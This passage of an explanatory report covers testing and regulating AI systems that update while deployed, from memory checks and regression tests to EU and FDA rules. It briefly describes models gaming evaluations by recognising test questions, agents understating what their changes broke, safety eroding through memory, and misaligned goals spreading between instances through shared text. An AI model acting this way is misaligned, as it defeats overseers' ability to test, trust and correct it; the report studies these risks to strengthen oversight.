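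*ConsistencyGate* (2026) measures both kinds of error. The contamination rate is the share of stored notes that are false, and admission recall is the share of correct notes that the program admits. Suppose an agent proposes 80 correct notes and 20 false ones, and the program admits 60 of the correct ones and five of the false ones. The program reduces contamination from 20% to about 8% (5 of 65), but it also rejects a quarter of the correct notes.

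Adding checks can increase that loss, a risk that *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examines. If a note has to pass five independent checks, and each wrongly rejects 3% of correct notes, the program rejects about 14% of correct notes. It could send doubtful notes to staff instead of discarding them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the raw record beside the processed notes, which would also let staff recover wrongly rejected lessons.

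Versioning makes it possible to undo an update. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory whenever an agent writes to it. Restoring a snapshot works much better than telling the model to ignore what came later. On questions about an earlier state of long conversations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% after a restoration and 2.3% when it was only given the instruction.

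Choosing the snapshot is harder. When the user described the desired version in words, ChronoMem picked the right one only 20.5% of the time on the same conversations, so staff should choose it by number or date. When ChronoMem restores a snapshot, it also deletes the later versions, so the shop would need separate copies of them for its records. ChronoMem can't undo actions the assistant took outside the memory, such as promising a refund by email.

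### What an average can hide

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) treats each new version of an agent as a software release and compares it with the current version case by case. The system rejected one proposed update that corrected 42 test cases but broke 28 that used to pass. A rule based only on the average score would have accepted that update, because the average rose.

In a test on web tasks, AgentDevel's case-by-case rule reduced the share of previously passing cases that broke during development from 14.8% to 3.1%. It did not improve the final score on separate tasks, which was 34.2% with the rule and 35.0% without it. The shop might still be better off with the rule, since customers rely on the answers that already work.

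*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than SCoL, also tests whether the improvement could be luck. It counts the test questions that only one of the two versions answers correctly. If the new version wins five of these and loses three, a fair coin would do at least as well 36% of the time, so SAGE rejects the update. With eight wins and no losses, the figure is 0.4%. SAGE can also count a loss more heavily than a win and limit the share of previously correct answers that an update may get wrong.

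The SAGE rule was tested on edits to the written instructions of four frozen models, with five benchmarks for each. The edits it accepted broke fewer correct answers than those accepted by a rule based on averages in 19 of the 20 combinations, and tied in the other. A strict rule could avoid breaking correct answers by rejecting every edit, but SAGE also had the highest final score in all 20.

### How many test questions are enough

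Small tests can easily miss a serious loss. Suppose the original assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests and an update lowers this to 97%, which triples the number it accepts. The number of test prompts needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.97. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real fall of this size 80% of the time. The result is 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 764. A slightly more exact formula gives 768, so the shop needs about 770 prompts per version.

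With 100 prompts, the shop would expect one failure before the update and three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with 770 prompts, it would miss a drop this large one time in five, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove the update is safe.

Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. The fewest are needed when the update adds new failures and corrects no old ones. Six new failures would then be statistically significant, and about 400 prompts would give an 80% chance of finding at least six.

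Repeated testing can also let useless changes through, because some will score well by luck if an agent proposes enough of them. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), small models revised their own instructions for school maths problems, and every revision was judged on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the rule "keep it if the score rose" accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement on fresh problems.

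PACE treats the evidence as a bet that starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by half each time only the new version is right and halves each time only the old version is right. PACE accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but with one early loss it takes ten wins. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the program checks.

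That limit applies to each revision separately, so PACE could still accept 2.5 out of 50 useless revisions on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) therefore divides one total allowance for errors among the revisions, giving each a smaller share than the last. ZayxShawn tried another correction across revisions and found it so strict that it sometimes rejected the one real improvement.

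### A budget for forgetting

These rules apply mainly to written instructions. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, apply a limit to LoRA adapters before merging them into a model's weights. An adapter passes if

f ≤ ε

where f measures forgetting and ε is the budget. They tried three measures:

- **Lost answers.** This is the fall in the share of correct answers to questions about earlier updates. The main budget was 7 percentage points.
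- **Lost confidence.** This is the increase in the average number of bits per token, which grows as a model gives its own answers less probability. The main budget was 0.08 bits, so the updated model had to remain about 95% as confident per token.
- **Changed outputs.** This is the KL divergence between the models before and after the update. The main budget was 0.7 bits per token.

If an adapter exceeds the budget, STABLE scales down the whole update by the largest factor between 0.1 and 1 that meets the budget. If no factor does, it rejects the adapter.

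Hoy and Celik tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in 12 runs of eight updates each. The table gives the model's average accuracy on the eight sets of questions, calculated from their totals, before any updates and after all eight.

| Measure and budget | Original model | After eight updates | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost answers, 7 points | 33.5% | 38.5% | +5.0 |
| Lost answers, 10 points | 33.7% | 37.8% | +4.1 |
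| Lost confidence, 0.08 bits | 32.2% | 34.9% | +2.7 |
| Lost confidence, 0.06 bits | 33.3% | 35.1% | +1.8 |
| Changed outputs, 0.7 bits | 32.6% | 34.5% | +1.9 |
| Changed outputs, 0.5 bits | 32.0% | 29.5% | −2.5 |

Measuring lost answers directly gave the best results. Hoy and Celik describe the top result as a 40% cumulative improvement, but that figure is the sum of the gains on all eight sets, which averaged five points. The individual scores had standard errors of roughly 5 to 10 points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

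The reported results don't include a run without a budget, so they don't show how much forgetting STABLE prevented. The measures also use only questions about earlier updates, so an adapter could pass while damaging unrelated abilities. With the 7-point budget, STABLE rejected no adapters but reduced the strength of about half of those it checked. A weakened adapter might no longer produce the target behaviour, so the shop would have to test for it again.

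### Small losses that add up

A limit on each update doesn't limit the total change across updates. In the run with a limit of 0.7 bits per update, the final model differed from the original by 1.56 bits.

Small drops in how often the assistant refuses harmful requests can also add up. Suppose the shop accepts any update that lowers the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. If 50 updates each lower it by 0.1 point, all of them pass, but together they reduce it from 99% to 94%, so the assistant accepts six times as many harmful requests as it did at first.

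The individual losses are also too small to detect. By the formula above, detecting a drop from 99% to 98.9% takes about 163,000 prompts per version, compared with about 210 for a drop to 94%. The shop should compare each candidate with the original version as well as the previous one. If it allows a total loss of one point, and the measurements are accurate enough, the eleventh update fails the check.

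The shop has to compare each new release with the original version, because comparing it only with the previous release would miss earlier losses. When the refund period changes, the shop should update the expected answer about that period and leave the others unchanged.

### Proposals for systems that keep learning

Some systems may change too often for a person to review every update. The Oxford article proposes drift limits, which would trigger new tests when a model moves too far from the tested version. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a "circuit breaker" that would pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable.

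A limit on the average KL divergence can miss a large change in a small share of conversations. Suppose 2% of customers are upset, and an update raises the chance of an improper promise to them from 10% to 60%. The KL divergence on that choice is 1.08 bits for upset customers but only 0.02 bits averaged over all customers. The shop therefore needs a separate limit for difficult conversations.

Update logs, another of the article's proposals, would record what a model learned in use. They would help staff find the cause of a failure but wouldn't prevent it. A log of changed weights should also include the experiences that led to each change, because staff can't tell from the weights what the model learned.

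Separating a model's stable parts from its changeable ones could protect its safety training from new lessons. The Oxford article notes that current models have no separate "safety weights". Chan asks whether developers could keep core beliefs in modules that don't change, or protect those beliefs with methods such as elastic weight consolidation. But Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests when it used its memory, even though its weights were frozen, so protecting the weights doesn't necessarily protect the behaviour. A separate program that blocks unauthorised refund offers would give the shop more protection, because the assistant's lessons couldn't change that program.

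Developers could also repeat character training to restore a model's values after other updates. Chan argues that such training is too expensive to do repeatedly at its usual scale. Short rounds would cost less, but one such round didn't fully restore safety in the misevolution experiments. Each round is also an update that needs its own tests.

Monitoring a model's internal mechanisms might reveal damage before its behaviour changes. The Oxford article compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine modifies itself. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. Researchers don't yet have reliable tools to do this, and current methods mostly describe models that stay fixed. Developers would also have to avoid training a model to pass the internal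 check, since such training hid knowledge in Song and colleagues' unlearning experiments.

### Objections to review

Frequent testing can become very expensive. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having a model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, and testing only their refusals, with 770 prompts per version, would require about 554 million answers a day. Grouping updates into daily or weekly releases would mean fewer tests, but if a release failed, staff would have to work out which update caused it.

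Review also delays useful corrections. While the shop tests the new refund period, customers may keep hearing the old one. Cursor's five-hour loop suggests that automatic tests can be fast, but a careful human review may take days. For an urgent correction, the shop could approve a short note after a few tests and have staff answer unusual refund questions until the full review is done.

A model may also learn to pass the tests without behaving better elsewhere. The Oxford article warns that a model could learn to recognise the formal questions evaluators ask and answer them more cautiously. Zhang found a related problem when the model that judged an agent's work could also read the agent's instructions and code. The agent's score rose from 78.5% to 83.5% on the development tasks but fell from 34.2% to 32.5% on separate tasks. The shop should keep some test conversations out of development,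 replace them regularly and prevent the assistant from learning during tests.

Reviewers may approve updates too readily, especially if they read dozens of harmless ones a day. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some testers had doubts. An agent's own account of an update may also be falsely reassuring. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent predicted 51.4% of the tasks its changes fixed but only 11.1% of those they broke. Reviewers should therefore see the failed test cases before the agent's explanation. The owners can also slip a few deliberately faulty updates into the queue, such as a note that drops the exception for February orders, and count how many the reviewers reject.

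## What do laws and developers' own rules require when a model changes?

The shop can decide how carefully to review an update to its refund assistant. Companies whose AI systems could do more serious harm have less freedom. The European Union's AI Act restricts changes to what it calls high-risk systems, the United States has a procedure for medical devices, and the largest AI developers have published rules for themselves. These rules all have to specify how much a system can differ from the tested version before it needs another test.

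### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act regulates systems mainly by what people use them for. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and some safety functions in products such as medical devices. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness.

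The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a later change that meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. In short:

substantial = unplanned AND (compliance affected OR purpose changed)

An ordinary refund assistant isn't a high-risk system, so it has no conformity assessment and none of its updates can trigger a new one. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a project that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, gives the example of a retailer that buys such a system. The retailer then starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and adds a feature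 that analyses video. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification, because they alter the system's purpose, data and functions and nobody had assessed the result.

CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level jobs.
- It retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly changes how well it works for different demographic groups.
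- It adjusts the scoring and lowers the cut-off, using settings the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

After a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment even if the same company keeps using it. The company that made the change may also become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

A change of purpose can have this effect without any technical change. If the shop built a tool on its general-purpose assistant to filter CVs, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE says it is unclear whether this also applies when staff only use the assistant to summarise CVs that they then judge themselves.

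### Changes planned in advance

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider set them in advance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A hiring system could therefore retrain every month without a new assessment, as long as the changes stay within that description.

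CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition covers more later changes, but the provider must show at the start that all of them would meet the requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the description before the system goes on sale.

Whether a change requires a new assessment depends partly on what counts as learning. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128*, which explains the article, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A system that writes its own notes and follows them seems to fit this description, even if its weights never change. An employee typing in a note probably doesn't, because the system didn't adapt by itself. That change could still be exempt from a new assessment if the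 provider had planned for such notes, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes to any system.

An exempt change to one system can still cause problems in another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and a second to raise an alarm if the patient gets worse afterwards. The second system uses the first system's estimate to set its alarm threshold. A planned update makes the first system more accurate but slightly changes what its estimates mean, so the alarms become less reliable even though nobody changed the alarm system. The Act's definition applies to one system at a time, so it is unclear who should reassess the combination.

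### Feedback loops and application dates

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must deal with any such feedback loops that remain.

Suppose the shop's hiring system learns from the people the shop hires. If it ranks applicants with career breaks too low, the shop hires few of them. The next round of training data contains few successful employees with career breaks, and the system ranks such applicants even lower. The provider could reduce this risk by having staff interview some applicants regardless of their rank. The article sets no numerical limit on how much bias may remain.

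The same article requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. If the system changes every week, that figure may soon be wrong, so the provider would have to keep measuring the accuracy.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't change the definition of a substantial modification, the feedback-loop duty or the exemption for planned changes. The Omnibus didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains the exemption, but the exemption has little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

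Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring system on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the requirements for years if its provider did not significantly change its design. This gives the provider a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the system fairer. The article and its explanatory recital leave unclear whether weekly retraining changes a system's "design" if the program around the weights stays the same. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

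### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The refund assistant runs on a general-purpose model, and the Act gives providers of such models separate duties, including documentation. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission generally presumes a significant change if

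C_modification > C_original / 3

where C is the amount of computation used in training. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

The shop is far below both thresholds. Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, and the shop's training uses the same amount of computation per token. The shop would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the developer's computation. With 100 conversations a day of 2,000 tokens each, that would take more than 68,000 years. The same is true whether the shop trains an adapter every week or changes the original weights continuously, and a memory note needs no training.

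The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. It also suggests that only the threshold matters, whereas Technology's Legal Edge describes a case-by-case assessment in which the threshold creates a presumption. Under that assessment, a modification below the threshold might still count if it had a large effect.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changes. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it misaligned, and took a tiny fraction of the computation used in its original training. The threshold is useful for deciding who has to keep documents, but the shop can't use it to judge whether an adapter is safe.

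A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own modification. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer's later training, including fine-tuning after release, is always part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer trained the shop's model continuously, the developer would remain responsible for it, but the model would legally remain the same one however much training it received.

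### Plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices apply for approval of future changes together with the device itself. The application includes a predetermined change control plan. The FDA announced final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued another version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain:

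1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. The method for developing, validating and implementing them.
3. An assessment of their effects.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might describe retraining the program every three months on new photographs from the same cameras. The method could require each new version to find at least 95% of the cancers in a fixed test set, and allow the detection rate to fall by no more than two percentage points for any group of patients. The assessment would explain how a retrained version could miss cancers and how the tests limit that risk.

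A version that finds 96% and passes the other tests can go into use, but one that finds 94% fails the plan's test. Mondaq's *FDA's final guidance provides practical approach for AI-enabled devices implementing post-market modifications* confirms that changes specified in an authorised plan, and made according to it, need no further FDA authorisation, though the company must document them. The plan doesn't cover accepting photographs from patients' phones, so the company may need a new submission for that change.

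The plan works much like the EU exemption, but the FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. It suits weekly or quarterly updates because each one produces a version that the company can test. Continuous training is harder to fit in because the company would need to describe specific modifications in advance, while what the program learned would depend on the patients it saw. The weights could also change again before a test had finished.

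### What developers require of themselves

The largest developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, under rules they write themselves. Early versions of these rules tied new tests mainly to training. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their rules.

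OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also covered changes to how it deploys an existing model, such as significant new features, if they meant that the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. A new memory system or harness could meet that test, but OpenAI decides what is significant. It is harder to say whether the notes that later build up in the memory would meet it, because no single note is likely to count as a significant change.

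This gap matters if a model's goals can change while it is in use. In May 2026 Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argued that tests before release could miss the most plausible near-term way for models to become consistently misaligned. A model might behave well in every test, but in use one instance of it might occasionally adopt a harmful goal when given an unusually ambitious task. That instance could pass the goal to others through shared code or other text they read. Redwood expects memory stores and training during use to become further routes for this spread. As an early example, it cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

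Redwood looked for discussion of misalignment spreading during use in documents about recent models from five companies, and found it only in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 contained no substantive analysis of how people might lose control of the model. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave more relevant evidence, for example about monitoring, and Meta's report on Muse Spark included an overall assessment, but neither discussed this risk. Several of these documents were system cards or model cards, which accompany a release, so the companies may have considered the problem internally without discussing it there.

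Redwood largely agreed with Anthropic's analysis, which relied partly on the premise that Mythos was too poor at carrying out long, secret plans to spread a goal unnoticed. But Anthropic's overall risk assessment didn't refer to that analysis, and Redwood expects the argument to fail as models improve. It recommends treating spread between instances as a separate risk and assessing whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout its use. Redwood considered the danger quite unlikely with the models of the time.

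In September 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which models had already left instructions for later instances. Redwood wants companies to assess this risk before they deploy a model.

### Three updates under each set of rules

The table shows how the rules apply to a note, a weekly adapter and continuous training of the weights. The refund assistant falls outside the EU's high-risk rules and the FDA's authority, so the rows for those two use the hiring system and the skin-cancer program.

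| Rules | Memory note | Weekly adapter | Continuous weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, hiring system | Unclear if an unplanned note changes who gets an interview | No new assessment if the provider planned the changes; otherwise it depends on their effect | Planned changes are exempt, but hard to define; the feedback-loop duty applies |
| EU general-purpose model rules, refund assistant | The shop doesn't become a provider | Far below the threshold | Far below the threshold for the shop; still the same model if the developer does it |
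| FDA plan, skin-cancer program | Depends on whether the plan covers notes that affect results | No new submission if the plan covers it and it passes the tests | Hard to describe and test in advance |
| Developers' own rules | A new memory system may count; a single note probably doesn't | Depends on the developer's view of what is significant | Older rules retested after a set amount of computation or time |

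The shop still has duties under other laws, such as those on deleting a customer's personal data.

Small losses that add up are also hard to classify under the EU definition. If 50 unplanned notes each make the hiring system slightly less accurate for older applicants, the system could eventually fail the Act's requirements. The definition refers to "a change", so it is unclear which note, if any, was the substantial modification. The provider could avoid much of this uncertainty by describing such notes in the first assessment, setting a limit there on the total loss of accuracy, and checking that limit in its ordinary review of updates.
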